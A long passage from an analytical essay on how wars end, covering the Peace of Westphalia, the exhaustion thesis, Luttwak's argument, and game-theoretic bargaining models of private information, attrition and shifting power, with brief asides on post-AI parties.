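The peace permanently assigned each bishopric, monastery and church income to whoever had held it on 1 January 1624. If a Lutheran prince had taken over a monastery in 1610, for example, and Catholic troops had recovered it in 1629, the Lutherans got it back. The same year governed worship. Lutheran subjects of a Catholic ruler could continue holding services if they had held them during any part of 1624. People without that right could usually still worship at home, send their children to schools of their own faith and attend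 services nearby, though their ruler might order them to emigrate. A prince who converted could therefore no longer require his subjects to convert too.

This "base year" had the great advantage that nobody had to say who deserved what. A Catholic could accept that a monastery had been in Lutheran hands in January 1624 without accepting that the Lutherans had any right to it. The choice of year still mattered a great deal. Protestants had wanted 1618, before their defeats, while the Peace of Prague had used a date in late 1627, after many Catholic gains. A review of a study of the rule, *Fuchs, Ralf-Peter, Ein ‚Medium zum Frieden‘*, calls the rule a highly artificial and therefore very fragile construct.

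The negotiators also gave Calvinists the same rights as Catholics and Lutherans, though they still excluded all other faiths. In the diet, Catholics could no longer outvote Protestants in religious disputes. When the estates divided along religious lines, on any subject, the two groups had to reach an "amicable agreement". Four cities with mixed populations, including Augsburg, had to divide public offices equally between Catholics and Protestants.

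The drafters had clearly learned from the failure of the 1555 settlement, since each of these rules addresses a complaint about it. They replaced a disputed principle about church land with a fact that people could look up, and they took away the voting advantage that had made the land so important. They also declared that no earlier edict, church law or agreement with the pope could override the treaty, and obliged all the parties to defend it regardless of religion. But they could not decide whether a majority could impose taxes, and left that question to the next diet.

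The parties had not changed their minds about religion either. The treaty repeatedly refers to a future reunion of the faiths, and its rules on church property were to become permanent only if the faiths did not reunite. The Peace of Augsburg had contained a similar promise.

### Did exhaustion end the war?

The traditional view is that the Thirty Years' War ended through mutual exhaustion. The political scientist Herfried Münkler argues this in his 2017 general history of the war. Schilling calls Westphalia "a peace of exhaustion" and quotes a contemporary poem about burned houses and empty stores, although he also thinks the peace depended on Europe's legal traditions. Wilson reports that the Empire's population did not return to its 1618 level until about 1713.

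In his review, however, Wilson argues that this account has depended on historians neglecting the later years of the war. The general histories he discusses devote between a seventh and a third of their coverage of the war to the years after 1635, and he suspects that the historians' own fatigue has influenced their explanation of why it ended. More detailed work on those years shows that governments used their armies for political ends and adjusted their diplomacy to the military results.

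Lothar Höbelt used Habsburg military archives to study the years from 1634 to 1645. He found that the two sides were roughly balanced into 1642, and that the Swedes came close to disaster several times. The balance shifted in 1645, when the Swedes crushed the imperial army at Jankau in Bohemia soon after defeating Denmark. The emperor's own lands then faced invasion for the first time since 1627. The peace congress was already under way, but Jankau forced Emperor Ferdinand III to begin serious talks. Derek Croxton's earlier study of French diplomacy traces a similar link between campaigns and bargaining, and shows how quarrels between France and Sweden gave the imperial army openings.

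The campaigns of 1647–48 make it harder to argue that a defeat that made a ruler negotiate was also a step towards exhaustion. Ernst Höfer, a former German army officer, found that the military situation was still undecided when the parties signed the peace, and Robert Rebitsch, Jenny Öhman and Jan Kilián have since confirmed this. The imperial commander, Piccolomini, had just forced the main French and Swedish army out of Bavaria, which saved the emperor's most important remaining ally. The Swedes had meanwhile captured and plundered the western third of Prague. Höbelt thinks this finally made Ferdinand give in. Rebitsch and his co-authors disagree, because Ferdinand had accepted the danger to Prague in order to concentrate his troops in Bavaria. They give more weight to Spain. France insisted that Austria stop helping the Spanish, and Ferdinand agreed only after Spain's ambassador had left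 the congress in June and its main army had lost to the French at Lens in August.

Sweden's diplomats could have used the attack on Prague to demand more, but they refused because they saw no clear victory ahead and their government could not afford to end the war without help. Sweden's lack of money had also been a reason to keep fighting, since a government that can't pay its soldiers can't easily send them home. In 1648 the imperial estates offered 5 million thalers to pay off the Swedish troops, and the Habsburgs secretly promised more. This money helped end the war, whereas the outsider's money in the thought experiment would have prolonged it.

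Wilson concludes that all the parties knew how urgent peace was but "had the means to continue fighting if they had wished". Höbelt estimates that the loot from Prague alone was worth as much as the 5 million thalers, and the Swedes had taken loot worth about 2.7 million more at Bregenz in 1647. The loot shows that the country still contained wealth, but it is weaker evidence of what governments could spend, because soldiers kept some of it and, as Wilson says, rulers struggled to make their richest subjects pay for defence even during an invasion. He adds that historians have hardly studied such hoarded wealth. His conclusion therefore does more to rebut the idea that the armies had collapsed than the idea that their governments were under severe financial strain.

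France provides better evidence that the strain was bearable. It made peace with the emperor in 1648 and went on fighting Spain until 1659, despite a series of revolts at home. If exhaustion had forced France to settle, we would expect it to have made peace with Spain too.

Defeat explains more of the outcome, but not all of it. In his lecture on the war, Wilson describes leaders on each side who kept seeking one more victory to get better terms, until the French and Swedes persuaded many German princes to abandon the emperor. Ferdinand then conceded just enough that his enemies preferred peace to risking a setback. Sweden gained territory on the Baltic and France gained part of Alsace. But Bavaria kept most of what it had won, Frederick's heir recovered only half of his lands, and the Habsburgs kept control of religion and of confiscated property in Bohemia and Austria. The clearest losers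 were the Bohemian exiles, whose cause had started the war.

Sweden's situation was close to Zartman's account of ripeness, since its diplomats saw no prospect of victory and had an acceptable offer. The account fits Ferdinand less well, because he was losing allies and had reason to think that waiting would make his position worse.

The treaty's later history also counts against exhaustion as a full explanation. Exhaustion may have helped bring about the treaty, but its religious terms remained part of the Empire's basic law until the early nineteenth century, long after the population had recovered, so something else must have kept them in place. Catholic Austria and Protestant Prussia fought several wars in the eighteenth century without reopening the religious settlement.

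### Did these terms need thirty years?

The main ideas were available long before 1648. Legal coexistence dated from 1555. Fuchs (2007), in *Für die Kirche Gottes und die Posterität*, studies Saxony's part in discussions of a base year at a conference in Frankfurt in 1631. Duhamelle, in *Fuchs, Ralf-Peter, Ein „Medium zum Frieden*, a review of Fuchs's later book, traces the principles behind the base-year rule back further. In 1573 Polish nobles had promised to keep the peace among several confessions without first fighting a long religious war.

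The faults of the Peace of Augsburg were also plain before 1618. Protestants had complained for decades about church lands and majority votes, and Calvinists knew that the treaty did not name them. In 1617, a committee of lawyers could have proposed that everyone keep what they then held, that Calvinists have equal rights and that neither side be able to outvote the other.

The terms of 1648 would probably have failed in 1618, because each side could still hope for something better. By 1629, when Ferdinand II ordered the return of church property taken since 1552, he was further from the eventual terms than anyone had been at the start. Much of the remaining war went into reversing that claim. Rulers may have learned from repeated campaigns what they could not get by force, but the war also created new obstacles that took some of the thirty years to resolve: exiles who wanted their estates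 back, a Swedish army that needed paying off, and foreign governments with territorial demands.

The war therefore seems to have done more to make the terms acceptable than to help anyone think of them. But this does not show that the war had to last so long. If France had stayed out in 1635, the Peace of Prague might have held, on terms more favourable to Catholics than Westphalia's. No one can know whether it would have lasted as well as Westphalia did.

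### Other religious wars in Europe

One war is not enough to tell whether its ending was typical. Te Brake's *Religious War and Religious Peace in Early Modern Europe* compares six clusters of religious war between 1529 and 1651, in Switzerland, Germany, France, the Low Countries and Britain. He finds that all six eventually led to lasting forms of coexistence, though in different ways.

Some religious wars ended in stalemate and a negotiated settlement, such as Augsburg, Westphalia and the Edict of Nantes, which gave French Protestants limited rights in 1598. In *Studying the 30 Years War Gives Me Hope about Our Religious Wars*, a History News Network essay for a general audience, te Brake lists what these three had in common. The rival groups recognised each other, every party received security guarantees, and there was a legal process or mediation for later disputes. But a larger number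 of agreements with similar terms soon failed. He thinks the successful ones differed in having the "grudging consent" of the people who commanded the armies or controlled the money. This is plausible and fits the payments to Sweden, but it is hard to measure consent separately from whether the agreement was kept.

Other wars ended in victory, as in England, Scotland and Ireland, or in partial victory, as when the Dutch Republic broke away from the southern Netherlands. One church then dominated public life, and others survived if they kept out of sight. Van Ittersum (2018), reviewing *Religious War and Religious Peace in Early Modern Europe*, mentions Dutch churches that looked like ordinary buildings from the street and a rock in an Irish hedgerow that served as an altar. Westphalia's formal equality between confessions was unusual. It also did not guarantee that settlements elsewhere would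 survive, and Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes less than ninety years after it was issued.

Te Brake finds that neighbours of different faiths had worked out ways of living together before the famous treaties, often against their rulers' wishes. The treaties gave legal force to some of these arrangements but did not create religious diversity. This suggests that rulers needed persuading more than their subjects did. But te Brake selected only cases of religious war, so his comparison can show how those wars ended but not whether religious peace required a war.

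### Luttwak's case for letting wars burn out

Luttwak argues that war can bring peace when all sides are exhausted or one wins decisively, so outsiders with no stake in a war should usually let it run its course. A ceasefire gives armies time to recruit and rearm. Humanitarian aid often feeds fighters along with civilians, and permanent refugee camps can keep a defeated people together and preserve its grievances.

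He also writes that hopes of military success must fade before compromise looks better than fighting. That describes a stalemate, which a mediator can sometimes persuade the parties to recognise long before they are exhausted.

Luttwak's best evidence comes from ceasefires that led to more fighting. He says the Arab-Israeli war of 1948–49 might have ended within weeks if two truces imposed by the UN Security Council had not let the armies recover. In Croatia and Bosnia in the 1990s, all sides used the pauses to train and equip more troops. Nagorno-Karabakh, where Azerbaijan returned to war 26 years after the armistice, also fits the pattern. These cases show that a ceasefire can postpone a decisive outcome, but not how often that happens, because Luttwak does not compare them with the ceasefires that lasted.

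In 1999 he wrote that the Dayton agreement had condemned Bosnia to remain three armed camps preparing for another war. Bosnia is still politically divided, but it has not gone back to war in the more than thirty years since Dayton. Walter's finding that civil war talks usually failed without an outside enforcer also counts against his advice.

Long wars are a further problem for Luttwak's thesis. Fighting in Sudan, Angola, Kashmir and Sri Lanka went on for decades without producing the expected exhaustion. Luttwak answers that only intense, widespread war uses up the resources it needs, and that these conflicts were mostly local or seasonal. That may be right, but it limits his thesis to the most destructive wars, where waiting for exhaustion does the most harm.

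The Thirty Years' War was destructive enough to test his argument, but it supports it only in part. Foreign intervention did prolong the war, as he would expect. But the Dutch, French and Swedes intervened for their own advantage, so advice to disinterested outsiders would not have stopped them. The Habsburgs won decisively at White Mountain, but the way they used their victory helped start the next phase of the war.

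In a later essay, Luttwak (2022) himself praises the European wars of the eighteenth century, which ended in polite negotiation while trade and even tourism continued. After France lost the Seven Years' War, its foreign minister, Choiseul, worked out much of the peace of 1763 and compensated Spain with Louisiana. Governments could evidently make peace well before they were exhausted. But those wars were between monarchs who shared a language and a court culture, so they are weaker evidence about enemies who disagree over what a good society is.

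## What fighting teaches the two sides

Governments often make peace while they could still fight on, so something besides their means to fight must change during a war. Perhaps each side learns what to expect from the other. Fearon gives two main reasons why rational leaders might fight even though both would prefer some available deal. One is a commitment problem, in which one side will later have reason to break the deal. The other is private information, in which one side knows something about its own strength, costs or resolve that the other doesn't, and has reason to mislead the other about it. If hidden facts help cause a war, fighting might help end it by revealing them.

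### When optimism rules out a deal

In the earlier example, A and B were dividing 100 units and agreed that A would win a war with probability 0.6. Suppose instead that A thinks it has a 0.8 chance of winning and B thinks it has a 0.6 chance. Each would still lose 10 units by fighting. A now expects 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 units from war and B expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50, so satisfying both would take 120 units.

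To put this generally, let *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> be each side's estimate of its own chance of winning, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be the costs of war as shares of the prize. A accepts a share *x* only if *x* ≥ *p*<sub>A</sub> − *c*<sub>A</sub>. B gets what is left and accepts only if 1 − *x* ≥ *p*<sub>B</sub> − *c*<sub>B</sub>. Some value of *x* meets both conditions only if

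*p*<sub>A</sub> + *p*<sub>B</sub> ≤ 1 + *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

Here the estimates sum to 1.4 and the limit is 1.2, so there is no settlement range. Now suppose that a year of fighting lowers the estimates to 0.65 and 0.45, which sum to 1.1, and that continuing would again cost each side 10 units. A will accept no less than 55 and B no less than 35, so A's share can lie between 55 and 65. The two sides still disagree, since their true chances must sum to 1, but the disagreement is now smaller than the cost of fighting over it.

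Higher stakes reduce how much the two sides can disagree and still settle, just as they narrow the settlement range. If the prize were worth a thousand times as much and the damage stayed the same, the limit would fall to 1.0002, and slight overconfidence on either side could rule out a deal.

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength, which he blamed largely on national moods. Fearon adds that military analysts may reach different conclusions because war is complicated. But neither explanation applies to perfectly rational leaders, who would draw the same conclusions from the same evidence. If they disagree, at least one must know something the other does not. Greater intelligence would therefore not be enough to prevent war. Clifton and colleagues likewise argue that highly capable AI systems might fail to avoid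 conflicts that the systems themselves consider costly.

### Why leaders can't simply ask

Fearon explains why the two sides may not be able to reach a deal by telling each other what they know and working out a joint estimate. Both want to avoid a war, but each also wants good terms. If A demanded less whenever B announced that it would fight, B would make the announcement whether or not it was true, and A would learn nothing from it.

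In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but German leaders discounted it. Their foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wanted to hide how firmly Germany backed Austria, so he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. Fearon suggests that this may be why the British foreign secretary did not see the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it was much harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

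A government can make its words more credible through steps such as mobilising troops, signing an alliance or making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. This works only if a less determined government would hesitate to do the same, usually because of the risk of war. Trying to prove resolve without fighting can therefore lead to war.

Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. If "almost certain" means 0.9, the two estimates add up to 1.4. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. Fearon notes that most historians think Japan would have accepted a compromise. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its troops, and explaining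 how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

Battles are harder to fake than boasts, because a weak army can boast as loudly as a strong one but can't win as often. Fearon concludes that states may even go to war to show how strong they are. A small nation may also fight a war it expects to lose so that others will think it hard to subdue.

### Battles and refused offers

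*The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev 2003) models a war in which two sides take turns proposing how to divide a stream of benefits. Whenever one refuses an offer, they fight a battle, which moves the winner a step closer to total victory. One side knows how likely it is to win each battle, but the other knows only that its opponent may be weak, moderately strong or very strong. If both knew the odds, they would settle at once, even though luck affects every battle.

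Battle results are one of two ways the uninformed side learns how strong its opponent is. In an invented example, A thinks B is equally likely to be strong, in which case A wins 30 per cent of battles, or weak, in which case A wins 70 per cent. After losing one battle, A should put the chance that B is strong at 70 per cent. If A loses three of the first four, it should raise that to about 84 per cent. A can never be certain, because a weak army sometimes wins several battles by luck.

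A refused offer can reveal an opponent's strength faster than battlefield results can. If A offers terms that only a weak opponent would take and B turns them down, A can immediately infer that B is strong. B could be bluffing, but it can't keep this up for long because refusing means more fighting. Slantchev argues that the willingness to endure combat may reveal more than the combat itself.

His principle of convergence holds that fighting stops being useful once the two sides can learn nothing more from it. They need to agree only on how likely the various outcomes are, so one side can make peace without believing it would lose. A state can also sensibly start a war that it expects to lose, if a stronger enemy overestimates it and will make concessions to end the war early. In the model, uncertainty helps weak states but forces strong ones to keep fighting to prove that they are not bluffing.

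The original proof contained a mistake. In it, a weak opponent accepts the first offer, a moderately strong one makes a reasonable counteroffer, and a very strong one holds out for one more round. In a note with the same title, Slantchev (2006) explains that a patient, moderately strong side might prefer to pretend to be very strong. Its proposals may then reveal nothing, so the other side has to learn from which offers it refuses. Slantchev finds versions of the broader principle in several other models of war, so it does not depend on this proof alone.

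How wars end gives some support to the idea that the two sides learn from fighting. In *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*, Fearon points out that if commitment problems were the only cause of war, fighting would stop only when one side won or something else, such as an outside power, made a deal enforceable. Yet most wars between states end in negotiated settlements, as do perhaps a third of civil wars, and some of these settlements involved no outsiders. Learning could explain those endings, but so could the rising costs of war.

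### The hurting stalemate as shared knowledge

Zartman's mutually hurting stalemate can be understood as a change in what each side expects from fighting. When both sides see that neither can win by escalating, they lower their estimates of their chances, and a deal that was impossible may become possible. The 1989 rebel offensive in El Salvador lowered both sides' estimates at once. Pechenkina and Thomas's finding about drawn battles in African civil wars is also consistent with this explanation.

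What each side knows about the other also matters. If A has privately lost hope of winning but thinks B still expects to win, A may see no point in making an offer, and B may be thinking the same about A. Part of what Zartman calls a way out is discovering that the enemy has also changed its mind.

But beliefs can also converge on a lopsided result rather than a stalemate. If both sides come to think that A has an 80 per cent chance of winning, their estimates of their own chances sum to 1 and they can settle on terms that favour A. This explains negotiated surrender, which ripeness theory handles badly, and the emperor's decision to begin serious talks after his defeat at Jankau in 1645.

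Pain can also make a settlement possible without teaching either side anything. Suppose A and B keep their original estimates of 0.8 and 0.6, but the expected cost of further fighting rises from 10 units each to 20. The limit rises to 1.4, and they can just about agree on 60 for A and 40 for B. Only future costs count, because a settlement can't recover past losses. Two armies may therefore make peace because they have learned more about each other, because they expect the next year to be worse, or both, and a historian can't tell which from the peace treaty alone.

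### Can mutual optimism cause a war?

Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argue that overconfidence on both sides can't explain war if both are rational. In their dice game, Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. They can then agree to bet on who has the higher one, and each pays a small fee if the bet goes ahead. If Alice is willing to bet on a 4, Bob, reasoning the same way, will bet only if he has at least a 4, so her 4 can't win. Once both realise this, they will bet only on a 5 or a 6, which makes a 5 a bad bet too. That leaves only the 6s, which could at best tie and lose the fee, so nobody bets.

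Fey and Ramsay prove a similar result for war. They assume that both sides start from the same beliefs before getting any secret information, that both know when a war is about to happen, and that war occurs only if both choose it. If they fought in some circumstances, each side's average chance of winning across those circumstances would have to be at least its share in a negotiated settlement plus its costs of war. The two sides' chances of winning sum to 1, and so do their shares, so adding the two conditions together would require 1 to be at least 1 plus the total costs, which is impossible. Fey and Ramsay extend the result to leaders who ignore bad news and to some who start from different beliefs.

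Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, object to the assumption that war needs the consent of both sides, because it lets one side impose peace terms on an opponent who would rather fight. In the standard model, which they defend, one state makes a final offer, and war follows if the other refuses.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A makes the offer and B has either a 70 or a 40 per cent chance of winning. Each side again loses 10 units if they fight, so a strong B will accept 60 and a weak B will accept 30. If A offers 60, it avoids war and keeps 40. If it offers 30, it keeps 70 when B is weak but has to fight when B is strong, which is worth 20 to A. A does better on average with the low offer if it thinks the chance that B is strong is below 60 per cent. War then occurs only if A is this optimistic and B is in fact strong. Slantchev and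 Tarar count this as war through mutual optimism.

Fey and Ramsay object that war happens in models of this kind only because the rules of the game don't allow another offer. When B refuses the 30, A learns that B is strong and would now gladly offer 60. Slantchev and Tarar reply that if B could be weak, moderately strong or very strong, one refusal may still leave A too hopeful to offer enough. They add that if A could always stop a war by reopening talks, B could never carry out a threat to fight, and A would have no reason to offer B more than B already had.

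Later papers by Fey and Ramsay drop the requirement that both sides choose war. *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011) argues that if either side can choose to fight, war can occur without mutual optimism, and vice versa. *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (2019) describes a war between two pessimists. A third of countries have a hidden weakness, and the rest are sound. A sound country has a 50 per cent chance of beating another sound country and a 65 per cent chance of beating a weak one, or 55 per cent on average. If war costs more than 5 per cent of the prize, a sound country expects to do worse by fighting than by splitting the prize equally. But if it expects every sound opponent to attack, its own choice matters only when the opponent holds back, and only weak countries hold back. Attacking then makes sense as long as war costs less than 15 per cent of the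 prize. Peace is also possible if both countries expect it.

Much of this dispute depends on whether a side that wants peace can get it. A threatened government can usually give in, but it can't make an attacker accept a compromise, so Slantchev and Tarar's assumption seems closer to most real crises. In their model, though, war comes from a calculated risk, and A can take that risk even when it thinks B is more likely than not to be strong. Optimism therefore predicts war less reliably than Blainey supposed. Fey and Ramsay are still right that an enemy's willingness to fight is itself evidence. If A puts its chances of winning at 0.8 and finds out that B puts its own at 0.6, A should consider that B may know something it doesn't.

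This also limits how well anyone can predict a particular war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that private information and commitment problems are necessary for war but do not guarantee it, and that explaining why a given crisis led to war is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

### When outsiders stop a war early

If wars end because the two sides have learned enough to settle, stopping one before its outcome is clear should leave a weaker peace. Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, accept that monitoring and penalties for cheating can help a peace agreement last, but argue that what the two sides expect from another war should matter too. If one side thinks it could get better terms by fighting again, the penalties must be heavier to deter it.

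The evidence on ceasefires reached under outside pressure is mixed. Pechenkina (2020), in *Third-Party Pressure for Peace*, studied ceasefires that began between 1914 and 2001. Those reached under diplomatic pressure were more likely to break down, economic pressure made no difference in the long run, and those reached under military pressure lasted longer. Outsiders may choose to step in where peace is already fragile, so Pechenkina also compared similar ceasefires with and without pressure, and the results held. This comparison can't account for differences that nobody recorded, such as how much the two sides hated each other. Even so, the result for diplomatic pressure is better evidence for part of Luttwak's argument than his own examples are, because it rests on a comparison with ceasefires reached without pressure.

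If ending a war early did harm only by cutting short what the two sides could learn from fighting, ending it by military pressure should do harm too. Perhaps it doesn't because a foreign army changes what both sides can expect from a new war, so the interrupted fighting matters less. NATO's bombing in Bosnia in 1995 and the troops it sent afterwards may have worked this way. If so, Luttwak's advice to stand aside is weaker than the case against halting a war by diplomacy alone.

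### What a substitute for fighting would have to reveal

A and B could settle without knowing exactly who would win, once their estimates of their own chances of winning summed to 1.2 or less. But a substitute for fighting would have to inform them about costs and resolve as well as strength, since A can misjudge what B will accept even when they agree on the odds.

It would also have to be at least as hard to fake as a battle, because a test that a weak party could pass as easily as a strong one would show nothing about strength. Both sides would need to trust the result and know that the other side trusted it too. The test would also have to reveal strength without destroying it. Japan, for example, could not have shown Russia its war plan in 1904 and still used it.

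Not everyone would want such a test. Slantchev expects strong states to favour openness and weaker ones to resist it, because weak states get better terms when others overestimate their strength. A refusal might therefore be a sign of weakness, but a strong party might also refuse in order to keep a weapon secret.

Resolve is probably the hardest thing to reveal. Inspectors can count missiles and engineers can test them, but they can't measure how many deaths a government would accept before giving up a province or a holy city. The government itself may not know until people start dying.

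## Why well-informed parties may still fight

Better information does not always bring a deal closer. British leaders in the 1930s were at first unsure how much Hitler wanted, and made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. By the summer of 1939 they knew his aims much better and had decided they would rather fight than accept them. Powell uses this case to argue that ignorance cannot explain every war. Ignorance is also a poor explanation of very long wars, because after the first few years the two sides usually understand each other's strength, tactics and resolve quite well. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 39 lasted at least ten years.

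### Holding out for better terms

Suppose A and B know everything about each other. In the original example they were dividing 100 units, and both preferred any division that gave A between 50 and 70 to an all-out war. They still have to choose one. Suppose only the two extreme deals are possible, and each side waits for the other to give way. Each year of waiting hurts both of them through arms spending, lost trade or skirmishes. Game theorists call this a war of attrition, a contest in which continuing hurts both sides and the first to give up loses the prize. The prize here is the 20 units between A's best and worst terms.

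Let the prize be worth *V* to each side, and let waiting cost each side *c* per period. If B knew that A would give up after exactly five years, B would wait, and A would do better to give up at once. In the balanced solution, therefore, neither side can predict when the other will concede, and each is indifferent between conceding now and waiting a little longer. If the other side concedes at rate λ, waiting for a short time d*t* wins *V* with probability λd*t* and costs *c*d*t*. The two are equal when

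λ = *c*/*V*.

Either side can end the contest, so it ends at rate 2*c*/*V* and lasts *V*/(2*c*) periods on average. Each side's expected losses from fighting are *V*/2, so their combined expected losses equal the value of the prize.

If A and B each lose 1 unit a year by holding out, each has about a 5 per cent chance of giving way in any year. The contest lasts ten years on average, so each side loses an average of 10 units. A is equally likely to end up with 70 or 50, which averages 60, but losing 10 leaves it with 50. B averages 40 and is left with 30. On average, both do as badly as if they had fought the war, although neither was wrong about anything.

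If each side lost half a unit a year, the contest would last twenty years on average, and the two sides would still lose 20 units in total. Past losses don't bring the end any closer. After ten years of deadlock at the original rate, A and B should expect another ten. A rise in the losses from each future year would shorten the contest. Zartman's theory, by contrast, suggests that pain eventually makes a conflict ripe.

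But if both sides in the contest expect A never to yield, B does best to concede immediately. *The Power to Hurt (2003)* describes another model in which fully informed states may fight even though peace is possible and fighting benefits neither. Powell thinks such models are a weak solution to the puzzle of war because they don't explain why the parties would fail to reach a peaceful outcome that both prefer.

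A and B could also split the difference at 60. Standard bargaining models predict that fully informed parties who can propose any division will agree at once. A long standoff between them therefore requires some restriction on their offers. Domestic politics could create one, because a leader who has spent months persuading ministries and interest groups to accept one set of terms may find it very hard to produce another.

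### When the deal is meant to last

Writers on international cooperation used to argue that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a state that cheats then has more to lose. In the model in Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), two states first hold out over which of two deals to adopt, then have repeated chances to break the one they chose. As earlier writers argued, the more the states care about the future, the easier a deal is to enforce. But they also bargain harder, because better terms will benefit them for longer and they lose little by holding out another year.

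Cooperation in the model produces benefits worth 1 unit a year. The first state gets *x* of this under the deal it prefers and *y* under the other. Having no agreement costs the two states *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> a year, and both discount the future at rate *r*. Unless one of them gives way at the start, the expected delay is

(*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub> − (*x* − *y*)]).

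In Fearon's illustration, *x* is 1, *y* is 0, each side's cost is 5 and the discount rate is 10 per cent. The average delay is then one year. It would be ten years with a discount rate of 1 per cent, and 100 years with a rate of 0.1 per cent.

A permanent settlement is the extreme case. If post-AI parties cared about the distant future almost as much as the present, each would have a strong reason to hold out for slightly better terms, even if that meant considerable losses. This conclusion assumes that only two deals are possible, though. Fearon notes that when parties can make any offer and have private information, some models predict faster agreement as delay becomes less harmful, while others predict slower agreement.

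His evidence supports his argument, but only loosely. Russia and Japan have gone without a settlement over the Kuril Islands for decades, at a cost in trade and investment, whereas governments often agree quickly on short-term matters such as joint intervention in currency markets. But permanent deals also tend to concern more valuable things, which could explain the same pattern. The early Cold War fits his argument better. In 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American arms production for ever, and that the United States should not give up this advantage without getting much in return. He knew the arms race was expensive but thought a better deal was worth waiting for.

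One remedy is an agreement that lasts for less time, since parties gain less by holding out over terms that will soon expire. The religious terms of Augsburg and Westphalia were officially provisional until the faiths reunited, which may have made them easier to sign. Deadlines can also help. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the decisive concessions in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' legal authority ran out. But in the later Uruguay Round, Congress extended the deadline and the two sides kept waiting.

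Fighting can end this kind of standoff, but it is a poor method. If fighting doubles the yearly losses, the simple contest lasts half as long on average, so the expected total loss stays the same. A deadline both sides believe in could get them to settle without those losses.

### Delayed economic reform

Economists have used the war of attrition to explain why governments put off reforms that everyone agrees are necessary. *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen 1989) considers a country with a large deficit that the government covers partly by printing money. Inflation hurts everybody, but the group that gives in first will pay more than half of the new taxes, so each group waits for another to give in. This version relies on private information, because no group knows how badly inflation is hurting the others, but the groups are again quarrelling over terms.

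After the First World War, parties in France, Germany and Italy agreed that deficits had to fall, but the left wanted taxes on capital and more progressive income taxes, while the right preferred proportional and indirect taxes. Raymond Poincaré's 1926 plan, which stabilised the French currency, closely resembled his plan of 1924. Israel's stabilisation programme of July 1985 contained many measures that the government had rejected earlier. As at Westphalia, people knew the main terms well before they accepted them. But France and Italy stabilised after the right had consolidated its power, and workers bore most of the cost, so these endings look more like one side's victory than a stalemate that hurt both.

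If pain makes rival groups settle, economic crises should bring reform. Easterly and Drazen (2001), in *Do Crises Induce Reform?*, found some support for this at the extremes. Countries did better after extremely high inflation than after moderately high inflation, and the same pattern held for the black market premium, the gap between the official and street prices of foreign currency. But they found no similar effect when they measured crisis by budget deficits, current account deficits or shrinking income per person. Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006), in *Who Adjusts and When?*, found that governments were more likely to bring deficits and inflation under control in a crisis, and also when they were newly in office or had a large majority and few constraints. This again suggests the ability to impose terms matters as well as pain.

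*Policies in Hard Times* (Gokmen, Onorato and colleagues, 2019) looked at 70 countries between 1973 and 2006 and found no such benefit. In the five years beginning with a financial crisis, democracies neither opened nor closed their economies, while autocracies reversed earlier reforms. The researchers think autocrats feared losing power and did this to win the support of powerful business interests. The study covers trade, agriculture, banking and similar policies rather than deficits, so it doesn't directly contradict the earlier results. A crisis may push rivals to deal with the problem hurting them without making them readier to compromise on anything else.

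The economist Dani Rodrik, in *Understanding Economic Policy Reform*, objects that the crisis hypothesis is close to a tautology. People consider reform only when existing policies are failing, and a crisis is an extreme failure, so it is no surprise that reform follows crisis. If a country in crisis does not reform, someone can always say that the crisis was not yet severe enough. Zartman's critics make the same complaint about ripeness. Rodrik would rather know why South Korea's politicians change policy at the first sign of trouble while Brazil's let the country come close to hyperinflation several times. Alesina and Drazen also take the unequal division of the burden as given, and Rodrik asks why governments don't simply compensate the losers.

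### When power is shifting

A and B may agree on terms today and still fight if one of them expects to be much stronger tomorrow. Suppose A would win a war now with probability 0.6, but both know that the probability will fall to 0.3 next year. If war again destroys a fifth of the 100 units, A can expect 48 by fighting now. If A waits, B will expect 0.7 × 80 = 56 from a war and will accept no less, leaving A at most 44. B would promise A 50 to prevent a war now, but both know that B would later have reason to break the promise. A therefore does better to attack, unless it could take enough in the meantime to make up the difference.

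Powell shows that bargaining breaks down in this way when the shift in power is larger than the surplus that peace preserves. In the example, the amount B can secure by force rises from 32 to 56, a shift of 24, while the surplus is 100 − 48 − 32 = 20. He finds the same mechanism in disputes over sources of power, such as Czechoslovakia in 1938, and in situations where attacking first gives a large advantage. He also treats indivisible prizes as a commitment problem. Two sides that both want a holy city could draw lots for it, with odds equal to their chances in a war, and avoid the losses from fighting, but it is difficult to get the loser to accept the result.

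Even a stable military balance can be too expensive to maintain. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might force the United States to consider starting a war at the best available moment. Post-AI parties could have a similar reason to fight if keeping the peace required them to stay armed forever.

War most obviously removes a commitment problem by eliminating one of the parties. But 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended short of total victory, according to Leventoğlu and Slantchev's *The Armed Peace* (2007), which suggests another way fighting could solve the problem. In their model, a surprise attack is tempting because the attacker knows its victim will soon want peace again and won't fight for long. As the war uses up resources, there is less to gain from another attack, and eventually the two sides can deter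 each other. By then each may be worse off than if it had given up the whole prize at the start.

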